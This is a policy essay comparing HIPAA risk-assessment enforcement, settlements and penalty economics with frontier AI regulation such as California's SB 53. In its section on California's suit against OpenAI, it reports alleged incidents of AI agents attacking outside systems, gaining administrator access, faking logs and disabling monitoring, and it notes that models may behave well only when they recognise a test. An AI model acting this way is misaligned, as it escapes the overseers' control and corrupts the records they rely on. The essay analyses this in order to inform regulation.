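Most cases start with a breach. An organisation that discovers one affecting 500 or more people has to tell OCR within 60 days, and OCR routinely investigates these reports. It asks for the risk analysis the organisation had before the breach, so writing one afterwards doesn't help.

In a typical case, an attacker got into the network of Spencer Gifts, an American retail chain, in November 2021 and used ransomware to lock its servers, including some that held records of its employees' health plan. The plan reported the breach in January 2022. OCR found that the plan had probably not analysed its risks accurately and thoroughly beforehand. In June 2026, HHS announced that the plan had paid $450,000 and agreed to two years of supervision.

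In such a settlement, the organisation agrees to do certain things and report on them to HHS, generally for three years, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreements*. If the two sides can't agree, HHS can impose a civil money penalty, which the organisation may fight in court, as M.D. Anderson did successfully. Settling spares both sides the risk of losing in court. The organisation doesn't admit liability, and HHS doesn't concede that the organisation obeyed the law. One drawback is that judges rarely decide what "accurate and thorough" means.

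Enforcement is slow. OCR has six years from a violation to begin a penalty case, and it sometimes needs most of that time. Assured Imaging, a medical scanning company, reported a ransomware attack in May 2020, and HHS announced a settlement in April 2026. An AI developer would have replaced its model many times over six years, while a clinic may still have the same server.

### What a corrective action plan requires

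The corrective action plan, the supervised list of repairs that comes with a settlement, often matters more than the payment. For example, HHS's agreement with MMG Fusion, whose software dental practices use to contact patients, includes a three-year plan. MMG's successor company signed the agreement in June 2025.

MMG first has to list every facility, device, data system and application that handles ePHI. It has 90 days from signing to send HHS a risk analysis based on that list, and HHS has 60 days to approve or reject it. If HHS rejects the analysis, it explains why, and MMG has 60 days to revise it. This continues until HHS approves. MMG then writes a risk management plan, with a timeline for the repairs, and HHS reviews that in the same way.

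MMG also needs HHS's approval for its security policies. One of them must require a new risk analysis every year, which is stricter than the Security Rule. Employees have to certify that they have read the policies, and MMG can't give patients' information to anyone who hasn't. If an employee or contractor breaks a policy, MMG must report it to HHS. A company officer must make a reasonable inquiry and then attest that each report is accurate.

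If MMG breaks the plan, it has 30 days to fix the problem or show that it is doing so. Otherwise, HHS can impose a penalty for the original violations. MMG agreed to pause the six-year time limit for penalties while the plan runs, so it can't avoid one by stalling until the limit expires.

The plan's main strength is that an official reads the whole analysis and can send it back. No American state AI law gives an official that power. But the plan is slow. Even if HHS approves everything on first reading, MMG could take 330 days to adopt its risk management plan, and each rejection could add about four months.

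A more serious weakness is that the reports MMG has to submit mostly cover policies and training, and don't have to include proof that MMG has reduced any particular risk. HHS can ask for more records, but a company could probably finish the plan with much better documents and only slightly better security.

### From Anthem to the Risk Analysis Initiative

The first agreement on HHS's list dates from July 2008, more than three years after most organisations had to comply with the Security Rule. The largest is from October 2018, when the insurer Anthem paid $16 million after a breach that affected nearly 79 million people. Another insurer, Premera Blue Cross, paid $6.85 million in September 2020.

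OCR's Risk Analysis Initiative began with a $90,000 settlement on 31 October 2024. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 settlements between January and August 2025 that involved poor risk analysis, followed by a six-month gap. The June 2026 settlement with Spencer Gifts' health plan was the initiative's 14th enforcement action, and OCR doesn't appear to have numbered any since.

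That number understates how often OCR raises the issue. In April 2026, OCR announced four ransomware settlements and alleged poor risk analysis in all of them, but its count for the initiative rose only from 12 to 13. In July, HHS announced a similar settlement with the hospital group OSF HealthCare and didn't count it towards the initiative. Even so, *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) reported in August that OCR had been announcing settlements at a significantly slower pace for a year and a half.

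The table compares the two large early cases with eight from 2026.

| Organisation | Announced | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem | October 2018 | Nearly 79 million | $16 million | $0.20 |
| Premera Blue Cross | September 2020 | Over 10.4 million | $6.85 million | $0.66 |
| Top of the World Ranch | February 2026 | 1,980 | $103,000 | $52 |
| MMG Fusion | March 2026 | About 15 million | $10,000 | $0.0007 |
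| Axia Women's Health | April 2026 | 37,989 | $320,000 | $8.42 |
| Assured Imaging | April 2026 | 244,813 | $375,000 | $1.53 |
| Consociate Health | April 2026 | About 136,500 | $225,000 | $1.65 |
| Star Group's health plan | April 2026 | About 9,300 | $245,000 | $26 |
| Spencer Gifts' health plan | June 2026 | 10,023 | $450,000 | $45 |
| OSF HealthCare | July 2026 | 53,907 | $552,250 | $10 |

### How OCR sets the amount

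The payments aren't proportional to the number of people affected. Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment centre in Illinois, paid about 78,000 times as much per person affected as MMG did.

The treatment centre also seems to have behaved better than MMG. Someone got into an employee's account through a phishing email, and the centre reported the breach itself. HHS (2026) alleged one violation, the lack of a proper risk analysis. MMG never told its customers that an intruder had taken their patients' data, some of which ended up on the dark web. OCR learned of the breach from a complaint more than two years later.

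The only reason HHS (2026) gives for MMG's low payment is that OCR considered the company's financial condition. It gives no reason for the treatment centre's payment. The HIPAA Journal's *Business Associate Settles HIPAA Violations Related to Unreported Breach* suggests another possible reason for MMG's, which is that the company may have to pay to notify 15 million people, at a cost of far more than $10,000.

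It makes sense for OCR to consider what a company can afford, because a fine that closed MMG would also end the corrective action plan, and patients might never learn that someone had taken their data. But another company that has hidden a breach could conclude from the two cases that reporting it would be a mistake. OCR could have reduced this risk by explaining how much it would have asked a company with more money to pay.

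In November 2026, four states took a different approach to a similar case, a breach at the medical transcription company Perry Johnson that exposed the data of more than 13 million people. Smalley (2026), in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*, reports that the company agreed to pay $300,000 and reform its security, and will owe another $9.7 million if it doesn't make the reforms. This arrangement lets a company short of money avoid 97% of the possible payment by fixing the problem, while keeping the penalty large enough to motivate it to do so.

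HIPAA's ordinary penalties have a milder version of this feature. HHS says that when an organisation breaks a rule through "willful neglect" but fixes the problem within 30 days, its penalties for breaking that rule can't exceed $250,000 a year. If it doesn't fix the problem in time, the limit is $1.5 million. Both figures are before inflation adjustments.

### Credit for recognised security practices

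Congress tried another kind of incentive in January 2021, when it amended the HITECH Act. HHS must now consider whether an organisation under investigation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include practices based on NIST's standards and on guidelines that the government developed with the health care industry. If the organisation can show that it used them, HHS may reduce its fine, end an audit early or soften the terms of a settlement. HHS can't fine an organisation more for not using them.

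The 12-month condition is good because an organisation can't qualify by adopting a framework the week after a breach. It also has to show that the practices were in place, so a policy manual alone shouldn't be enough. But the law doesn't say how large the discount should be, and OCR didn't mention giving one when it announced the eight 2026 settlements in the table. If organisations can't tell what the discount is worth, few are likely to change their plans to get it.

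### When a real assessment pays

Suppose an organisation already has a paper risk assessment and is deciding whether to replace it with a real one. It will come out ahead if

C < pF + dL.

Here C is the extra cost of the real assessment, including the repairs it leads to. Keeping the paper assessment carries a probability p of a penalty of size F. The real assessment lowers the chance of serious harm by d, and L is the part of the cost of that harm that the organisation itself would pay.

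HIPAA's record gives a rough idea of the numbers. OCR announced at least 25 settlements involving poor risk analysis between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 14 a year. Organisations reported 721 large breaches in the 2023 fiscal year. If those rates are typical, about 2% of large breaches lead to a payment. A hospital group with a 2% chance of a large breach each year would then have

p = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

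or one chance in 2,500. The median payment in the eight 2026 settlements and a later one with Lehigh Valley Health Network was $320,000. The threat of a penalty is therefore worth 0.0004 × $320,000 = $128 a year to the hospital group.

The organisation's own losses matter much more. Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items as Health Care Data Breaches/Settlements Continue* cites IBM's estimate that the average health care breach cost $6.64 million in its 2026 study. If a real assessment cut the hospital group's chance of a breach from 2% to 1%, it would save

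0.01 × $6.64 million = $66,400 a year.

The group should be willing to spend up to about $66,500 a year on a real assessment, and the penalty accounts for only 0.2% of that. If a credit like the one from 2021 halved the fine, it would be worth $64.

These figures are only illustrative. The group would save only a tenth as much if the assessment lowered the chance of a breach by a tenth of a percentage point. F should also include the cost of following a corrective action plan, which could easily exceed the payment. But F would have to be hundreds of times larger to be comparable to the group's own losses.

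Lawsuits account for some of those losses. After attackers broke into Lehigh Valley's systems in 2023, they posted sensitive photographs of patients online. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Lehigh Valley paid OCR $800,000 in October 2026, having already agreed to a $65 million settlement with patients. DaVita, a dialysis company, agreed to pay $15 million over a breach that affected 2.7 million people (Hughes, 2026, *DaVita agrees to pay $15M to settle claims from data breach*). Patients sue because of a breach, so an organisation with an empty risk assessment pays them nothing if it is never breached.

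The calculation looks worse for a small clinic. Suppose a breach would cost it $500,000 and a real assessment costs $10,000. If the assessment cuts the yearly risk of a breach by one percentage point, it saves the clinic $5,000 a year. At the current p, the fine would have to be about $12.5 million to make up the difference, which no small clinic could pay. If p were 5%, a fine of $100,000 would be enough. To reach 5%, OCR could check one clinic in ten each year and catch half of the paper assessments it came across, but that is far more than its investigators could manage.

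### Eight minutes of revenue

Catching AI developers may be easier, but the penalties are tiny compared with their revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, about $128,000 a minute, the company took in enough to pay SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million in about eight minutes, and New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in about 23 minutes.

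Suppose a proper assessment of a new model costs $10 million, including the cost of delaying its release. Even if the state were certain to catch a developer that only did the paperwork, a single $1 million penalty would be too small to make the proper assessment worth paying for. A court might find many violations in one case, which would raise the total penalty, but a developer can't count on that when it decides what to spend.

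The developer does have other reasons to care. Suppose a real assessment lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the catastrophe would wipe out the company's entire value of $200 billion. Then

dL = 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year.

A company that believed these numbers would pay for a very good assessment without any law. But if the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage overall, the same reduction in risk would be worth $5 billion a year to the public. A $1 billion assessment would then be worthwhile for the public but not for the company, because the company can't lose more than it has.

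A company may also believe that its models are already safe. It will then think d is close to zero, and a paper assessment won't give it any reason to change its mind.

### Why larger fines could make frameworks vaguer

Under SB 53, a higher fine for violating a framework could lead developers to write weaker frameworks.

Suppose a developer's lawyer reviews a draft framework with 20 specific promises, such as finishing a certain test at least ten days before release. She thinks each promise has a 5% chance of going wrong in a given year, through a mistake or a missed deadline. The chance that the developer breaks at least one is

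1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If she keeps only five promises and turns the rest into statements that the company "may consider" doing something, the chance falls to 23%. The change costs nothing and requires no extra safety work. The engineers might persuade her to leave the promises in if the fine were $1 million, but she would probably insist on taking them out if it were $1 billion. A developer that wants to do all 20 things can still do them, but outsiders can no longer hold it to them.

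Penalties can discourage candour. An organisation that writes "high risk" next to a problem and doesn't fix it has created evidence against itself. HHS cited M.D. Anderson's own risk ratings when it announced the hospital's penalty. HIPAA's penalties are also highest for willful neglect, so a written warning that managers ignored could lead to a larger penalty than not knowing about the problem would. A manager who knows this might ask the assessor to write "medium" instead, or to discuss the problem by phone.

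HIPAA partly protects against the incentive to write less by making a poor risk analysis a violation too. A clinic that leaves a problem out of its analysis to avoid having to fix it can face a penalty for the omission. SB 53 mostly lacks this protection.

### Making vagueness more expensive

Legislators can reduce the incentive to write less by specifying what developers must promise. If the law requires every framework to give a numerical threshold for each listed danger, a developer's lawyer can't delete the thresholds. The lawyer can still try to make them meaningless, so someone has to review the framework and be able to reject it. HHS has this power under MMG's corrective action plan. MMG must report every breach of its own security policies, which could otherwise encourage it to write loose ones, but HHS has to approve the policies first.

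A regulator that approves a framework takes on some responsibility for it. After an accident, the developer could argue that the state had accepted its methods. The law could address this argument by stating that approval means only that the document is complete and specific enough to enforce, not that the model is safe.

Confidential filing would encourage developers to be candid. A developer might tell a regulator that its monitoring misses 8% of staged attacks, but it would be reluctant to tell customers, competitors and hackers. SB 53 already keeps summaries of internal-use risk out of public records. But nobody outside the government can judge the quality of a confidential assessment, and a weak regulator may overlook its flaws. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to file the full assessment confidentially and publish a summary, with an outside auditor checking that the two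 agree.

Confidentiality doesn't stop the state from using the document in court, so a developer would still have a reason to leave things out. Credit for self-reporting, in the form of a lower penalty, addresses this more directly. If the state discovers 20% of hidden violations, a developer that hides one expects to pay 20% of the fine. With a maximum fine of $1 million, that is $200,000, so the penalty for a self-reported violation has to be less than $200,000. A developer shouldn't get credit for reporting the same violation every year, or for reporting one after learning that a journalist is about to reveal it.

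Whistleblower protection raises the chance that hidden violations come out. The employees who wrote an assessment know which risks their manager told them to remove, and an auditor might never find out. But reporting colleagues is unpleasant even for an employee who is protected from being fired. SB 53 may also give less protection to an engineer whose job doesn't involve safety risks if she discovers that nobody ran a promised test.

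The most direct remedy is a penalty for leaving out a serious risk. A lawyer who deleted an awkward paragraph would then create a violation instead of preventing one. The main difficulty is that a risk looks obvious once a disaster has happened, so a regulator may blame the developer for missing something that nobody had thought of. The law could limit the penalty to risks on an official list and risks that the developer's staff had raised in writing. The second category might discourage staff from writing risks down, so the protection for employees would have to cover those who do.

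None of these measures is enough alone. Required content and a penalty for omissions probably matter most, because the other remedies only help the state learn about a developer's promises, which is of little use if the developer can avoid making them. Larger fines would be useful after that. A penalty like Perry Johnson's, most of which is due only if the company fails to fix the problem, would be safer than a flat fine because it gives the company less reason to hide the problem.

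### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face will test how the state can punish a developer for unsafe conduct. The Attorney General filed it in San Francisco Superior Court under two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also seeks civil penalties.

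The unfair competition claim relies largely on the difference between OpenAI's public assurances about its testing and what it did. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It also alleges that, besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. In another alleged attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

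The nuisance claim concerns the danger to everyone else. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. In terms of the calculation above, the state wants OpenAI's L to include more of the harm that other people suffer. This claim may be the harder one to win, because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the attack on Hugging Face did limited damage. The state will probably need to persuade the court that the continuing risk is itself the nuisance.

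OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. His point about the industry is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because similar problems at other companies don't show that OpenAI's assurances were true.

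The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knows about. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. Both could be partly right, because a company can publish long reports about one attack and still resist handing over a list of the others.

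The dispute shows how a developer's candour can be used against it. According to Boone, the attorney general cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both are useful to people who work on AI safety, but a lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise against publishing anything similar. However, the state also objects to confident promises and withheld records, so a developer that had been frank from the start would have given it less to complain about.

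### Why the suit doesn't rely on SB 53

The complaint's first page doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. California's unfair competition law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice.

The attorney general hasn't given a public reason for this choice, but several are likely. California's Office of Emergency Services had already said that SB 53 didn't require the attack to be reported, which would have weakened a claim about late reporting. To show that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would have to deal with any ambiguity in the framework's wording. To show a violation of SB 53's ban on misleading statements, it would have to overcome the good-faith exemption, whereas under the unfair competition law it generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public.

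The older laws may also provide stronger remedies than SB 53. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count violations by the number of people a company misled. The maximum penalty for more than 400 violations would exceed SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. A judge can also order OpenAI to fix its testing under a nuisance claim, whereas the main sanction for violating a framework under SB 53 is a fine.

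If the state wins this way, developers will have less reason to think that a vague framework protects them, because a blog post or an interview could also create liability. They may keep their assurances accurate, or they may stop giving them, which would leave the public with less information and the state with less to enforce. A duty to assess and disclose particular risks would prevent the second response, but the unfair competition law contains no such duty.

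Around the start of December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator announced a bill to strengthen guardrails on AI and set "speed limits" on its development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Slower development would give developers more time to assess each model, but they could spend it writing a longer version of the same vague framework unless the bill also specifies what an assessment must contain and makes it a violation to omit a known danger.

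## Whether risk assessment duties reduce harm

Stricter drafting and larger penalties are worthwhile only if real risk assessments prevent harm. There is little evidence on whether they do under HIPAA. Researchers have studied hospitals' security technology and hospitals' statements about their security, but both are only indirect evidence about risk analysis. The best evidence that a planning duty can reduce harm comes from American factories, which cut their toxic releases faster when their states made them write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals.

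### Why the breach count proves little

Reports of large health data breaches rose from 2 in the 2010 fiscal year to 721 in 2023, according to the HHS inspector general. The Security Rule was in force the whole time, but the rise is weak evidence that it failed. The duty to report large breaches was new in 2010, which makes that year a poor baseline.

Cyberattacks on health care also increased dramatically, according to a report cited in *Recommendations to Strengthen the HIPAA Security Rule* (2023), a letter from NCVHS, a committee that advises the health secretary. Hospitals moved from paper to electronic records, which gave attackers more to steal. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that a stolen medical record was worth $50 to criminals, compared with $1 for a stolen Social Security number.

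Suppose attackers try to break into hospitals 1,000 times in one year and succeed 10% of the time. Ten years later, they try 10,000 times and succeed 5% of the time. Breaches have risen from 100 to 500, even though hospitals have halved the attackers' success rate.

Better detection also raises the number of reported breaches. If hospitals used to notice half of their breaches and now notice 90%, reports will rise by 80% with no change in security. A good risk analysis could cause some of that rise, because a hospital that starts reviewing its access logs will find intrusions it would once have missed. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on toxic releases from American factories, similarly argues that closer monitoring can push reported pollution up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. New York's duty to report AI incidents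 starts in January 2027, and a jump in reports that year would be weak evidence that models had become more dangerous.

None of this shows that HIPAA's risk assessment duty reduced harm. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar organisations with and without the duty, but HIPAA applied to nearly all health care organisations at about the same time.

In 2016, OCR randomly assigned covered entities to either a security audit or a privacy audit, unintentionally coming close to a useful experiment. The two groups should have been similar beforehand, so a later difference in their breach rates would be evidence about the effect of the security audit. But the groups are probably too small to detect anything but a huge effect. If 2% of organisations have a large breach each year, the 63 in the security group would have only about six in five years.

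### Security technology in American hospitals

Angst and colleagues followed about 80% of American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a sample that grew from 3,998 hospitals to 5,882. They counted the security technologies each hospital used, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners, and matched the hospitals to 938 breaches, mostly from a public list.

The researchers wanted to know whether security technology works better at "substantive" adopters, which build it into their daily work, than at "symbolic" adopters, which have it mostly for show. This distinction comes partly from Meyer and Rowan's work on decoupling. They couldn't observe the difference directly, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. They labelled the group whose chance rose steeply "symbolic" and then checked which kinds of hospital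 tended to belong to it.

Symbolic hospitals were more likely to be small, old, for-profit or religious, to belong to a small hospital system, and to be slow to adopt new technology. Teaching hospitals were much less likely to be symbolic, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. In 2005, the estimated chance of a breach was about the same for symbolic hospitals as for the others. By 2013, among hospitals with an average amount of security technology, the estimated yearly chance was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic ones.

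That gap is less informative than it looks, because the model used the breaches to form the groups. If someone sorts drivers by how many accidents they have and calls the worse group "careless", the "careless" drivers will necessarily have more accidents. The types of hospital in each group offer some independent support for the labels, but small, old hospitals could have more breaches for other reasons, such as a lack of money.

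The symbolic group must also have been small. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals had a breach in 2013. If the group's chance of a breach was at least 38%, it can't have contained many more than

121 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 320 hospitals,

or about 5% of the total. OCR's auditors gave half of the organisations they checked a 4 or a 5 for risk analysis. Poor risk analysis by OCR's standard is therefore probably far more common than symbolic adoption in this study.

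Across both groups, hospitals with more security technology had more breaches. Even among the substantive hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 46% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and this association did not weaken significantly later. The technology probably didn't cause the breaches. The researchers averaged each hospital's amount of technology over the whole period, so a hospital that bought protection because of a breach would appear to have been well protected beforehand. Hospitals with more technology may also hold more data or be better at noticing intruders.

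The researchers counted a hospital system's breach against every hospital in the system, reasoning that most of the hospitals used a patient index shared across their system. This gave them 515 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010, whereas an earlier study of the same databases had found 234. It may also explain why their yearly total rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007.

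The safest conclusion from the study is that a list of security products is poor evidence of a hospital's security. OCR's auditors had reached a similar view when organisations sent them purchase records instead of a risk analysis. The study doesn't establish that building technology into daily work prevents breaches, and it didn't examine any risk analyses.

### Hospitals that attested to a risk analysis

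Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, asked more directly whether compliance makes hospitals safer. They used data from 243 hospitals, including how compliant each hospital believed it was. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. Compliance may add little at these hospitals because they already do most of what the law requires. Hospitals may also judge their own compliance badly.

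A 2018 study by the same two researchers comes closer to testing a risk analysis duty. It concerns the federal incentive programme for certified electronic record systems. To qualify, hospitals and doctors had to attest that they had done or reviewed the risk analysis that HIPAA requires and had corrected the security deficiencies they identified. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide for doctors from the software company SOAPware, shows that they attested by answering a yes-or-no question.

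The researchers matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that hadn't, then compared how breaches changed in each group. This addresses the main problem with the national count, because a general rise in attacks should affect both groups.

Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attesting made no difference to deliberate breaches by insiders.

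The early rise in accidents could mean that staff made mistakes with unfamiliar record systems, or that they had started to notice and report mistakes they used to overlook. The short-lived fall in outside breaches is consistent with hospitals fixing their most obvious problems to qualify for the money and then losing interest. But the hospitals chose when to attest, and those that were ready early may already have been improving in ways that matching could not account for.

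Attestation also came with a new or upgraded record system, so the study can't separate the effect of the risk analysis from the effect of the software. Because HIPAA already required every hospital in both groups to analyse its risks, the study measures only what the programme added to HIPAA. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a one-off statement of compliance has a lasting effect.

### Factories that had to write plans

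The evidence from factories is stronger because some states imposed a planning duty and others did not. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, comparing those under the planning laws for toxic chemicals that 14 states adopted in the 1990s with other plants. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that the reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds larger than at comparable plants.

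This is a striking result for laws that could be as weak as the one in Massachusetts, which doesn't make companies follow their plans. The Massachusetts law is strict in one respect, because a state-authorised planner must certify that each plan meets the law's criteria (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). It was also a compromise that industry accepted when activists seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals, so companies had a reason to show progress before the legislature returned to the subject.

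*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covers nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and finds that state pollution-prevention programmes cut toxic releases by 11–15%. An effect that large over 16 years probably didn't come entirely from the first round of plans, though the overall figure could hide an effect that faded. A plant will probably find the cheapest savings in its first plan, leaving less for later ones. But researchers and officials at a Harvard workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe expected some of the largest benefits to come later, when a company next designs a product or production line.

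Neither study can completely rule out other causes. A state may pass a planning law because its residents are becoming less tolerant of pollution, and their pressure could lead factories to pollute less even without the law. Factories also report their own releases, so some of the reported reduction might not be real.

Other evidence that Coglianese and Nash collected shows that a programme can easily get credit for improvements that had other causes. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme that started in 1998. They reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme started. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved after the federal government set a public goal for it, but a study concluded that government enforcement played a major role.

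Formal management systems don't always reduce harm either. British sites with an environmental management system kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without one, but had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. Their files alone would have given an auditor too favorable an impression. Most of the more recent studies that Coglianese and Nash cite find a link between such systems and lower pollution, although companies that adopt one by choice may have been more careful to begin with. Bennear and Coglianese (2012) review flexible environmental rules more broadly in *Flexible Environmental Regulation* and describe the gains as marginal and at times only potential.

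The factory results probably overstate how well planning duties would work for AI. A factory that uses less solvent saves money on solvent, so the search for improvements can pay for itself. Many AI safeguards only add cost and delay. The 16-year study also found that plants responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Much of what an AI developer does inside the company is harder to monitor than emissions from a chimney.

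### Prescribing the controls instead

A regulator that doubts the value of risk analysis could tell organisations which protections to install. NCVHS recommended that HHS prescribe some controls but keep risk analysis. The committee heard repeatedly that health care organisations did too little risk analysis because they lacked resources, were confused about methods, or found it too expensive. It also blamed HHS for issuing too many guidance documents that were too long and too hard to follow.

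The committee wanted every organisation, whatever its size, to meet the same minimum. The minimum would include naming a qualified security official, getting rid of default passwords, keeping backups offline and installing critical patches within a reasonable time. Each organisation would then use a risk-based approach to decide what else it needed. A two-doctor practice would therefore have a backup even if its risk analysis was poor.

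HHS proposed a revision of the Security Rule along these lines on 6 January 2025. Under the main requirements listed by Sidley, an organisation would have to keep an inventory of its technology and a map of how ePHI moves through its systems. It would have to encrypt ePHI, with limited exceptions, and use multi-factor authentication, where staff need a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to log in. It would also have to scan for weaknesses, have people try to break in, and audit its compliance every year.

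The proposal would also largely end the category of "addressable" measures, so a hospital could no longer use a paragraph in its risk analysis to justify leaving its laptops unencrypted. It would still require risk analysis, in more detail than before. Nishimura, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, says organisations would have to repeat the analysis every year and whenever circumstances required.

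The main objection is cost. OCR estimates that organisations would spend more than $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four, or roughly $33 billion in total. At IBM's average of $6.64 million for a health care breach, the rule would have to prevent

$6 billion ÷ $6.64 million ≈ 900 breaches a year

to pay for itself after the first year. That is more than the 721 large breaches reported in the 2023 fiscal year.

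This calculation probably understates the proposal's benefits. IBM's figure covers the cost to the organisation and leaves out much of the harm to patients. NCVHS cites news reports that linked ransomware to deaths, including that of a baby in Alabama whose heart-rate display was unavailable during the birth. A few breaches are also far larger than average. But the calculation shows that the benefits aren't obvious, and a small practice would find it especially hard to pay.

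The other objection is that fixed rules go out of date. Encryption is one of the most settled security controls, yet NCVHS wants organisations to start planning to replace current methods because quantum computers may one day break them. An organisation that has ticked every item on a prescribed list may also stop looking for problems that aren't on it.

HHS had not finished the revision by the start of June 2026. If HHS adopts it as proposed, organisations will have 240 days from publication to comply.

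### The limits of prescription on oil rigs

Offshore drilling is a closer parallel to frontier AI than patient records are, because its worst accidents are rare and enormous. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released 4 to 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. American rules at the time were highly prescriptive and required a lot of redundancy in safety systems, according to the Nicholas School of the Environment's *Beyond Belts and Suspenders*.

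In a conference paper with the same main title, Bennear (2012) argued that this approach missed human factors that affect several backups at once. Suppose a rig has two barriers against a blowout and each fails in one emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency out of 10,000. But suppose that in one emergency out of 1,000, a tired crew misreads the pressure and switches off both barriers. The chance of losing both is then about eleven times as high. Requiring a third barrier would help little if the same crew could switch that off too.

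Bennear (2015) found in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* that the United States, the United Kingdom and Norway were converging on a combination of prescribed controls, management duties and strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage it causes even if it wasn't careless. This convergence is some evidence for the combination, since all three countries have long experience of drilling, though they may have copied one another. The National Academies warn that mixing types of rule can give companies conflicting incentives. For example, a company might spend its safety budget on the valve that inspectors check and leave nothing for the training that its own assessment recommended.

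### AI safeguards that a law could specify

Coglianese and Lazer set two conditions for management-based duties, that results are hard to monitor and that firms differ a lot. Frontier AI clearly meets the first. It is less clear that it meets the second, since the few companies that train the largest models have much more in common than hospitals and two-doctor practices do. The speed at which models change is a better argument against prescribing AI safeguards than differences between firms.

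A safeguard is ready to go into law if it works much the same way at every company, an inspector can check it, and it will probably still be useful after the next few models. The table applies this test to some of the safeguards in the record so far. The answers are judgments, and some could change within a year.

| Safeguard | Ready to prescribe? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and multi-factor authentication for stored model weights | Yes | Other industries already use both, and an auditor can check the settings |
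| An inventory of models, test environments and agents' permissions | Yes | It takes work but no new science |
| Activity logs stored where agents can't change them | Mostly | The method is familiar, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs, so testers should try to defeat it |
| Monitoring of every run in which a model can use tools | Coverage yes, method no | A regulator can check whether monitoring was on, but the best way to detect misconduct is still changing |
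| Isolation of test environments | Partly | A law can ban unnecessary internet access but can't rule out unknown flaws |
| Filters against dangerous requests | As a test result only | Attackers adapt, so a required design would soon be obsolete |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | No | A model may recognise the test and behave well |

A law requiring an isolated test environment might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI believed it had one. But OpenAI left out monitoring, and a law that required it for every such test run would have covered that omission.

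The safeguards that are settled enough for a law to prescribe mostly protect against theft and carelessness. The least settled ones concern what a model will do when nobody is checking, which is where the most serious risks are. A law that required only the settled safeguards could therefore miss the main danger, so developers would still have to assess the other risks themselves.

### How far the comparison with HIPAA holds

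The case for outside checks is stronger in AI than under HIPAA because there are far fewer organisations to check. The Security Rule covers a vast number of organisations, and HIPAA's record reflects the fact that most of them expect nobody to check their risk assessments. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so a regulator could read every large developer's assessment every year.

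The same difference weakens the lesson about confusion. Many of the organisations that failed the 2012 audits didn't know what the rule required, but a company with hundreds of engineers and its own lawyers can hardly claim that. If it produces an empty assessment, it has probably chosen to or doesn't know how to measure the risk, and a free template won't help with either. Having so few companies also makes Bennear's study nearly impossible to repeat. With six companies, a researcher couldn't separate the effect of a new law from everything else that changed in the same year.

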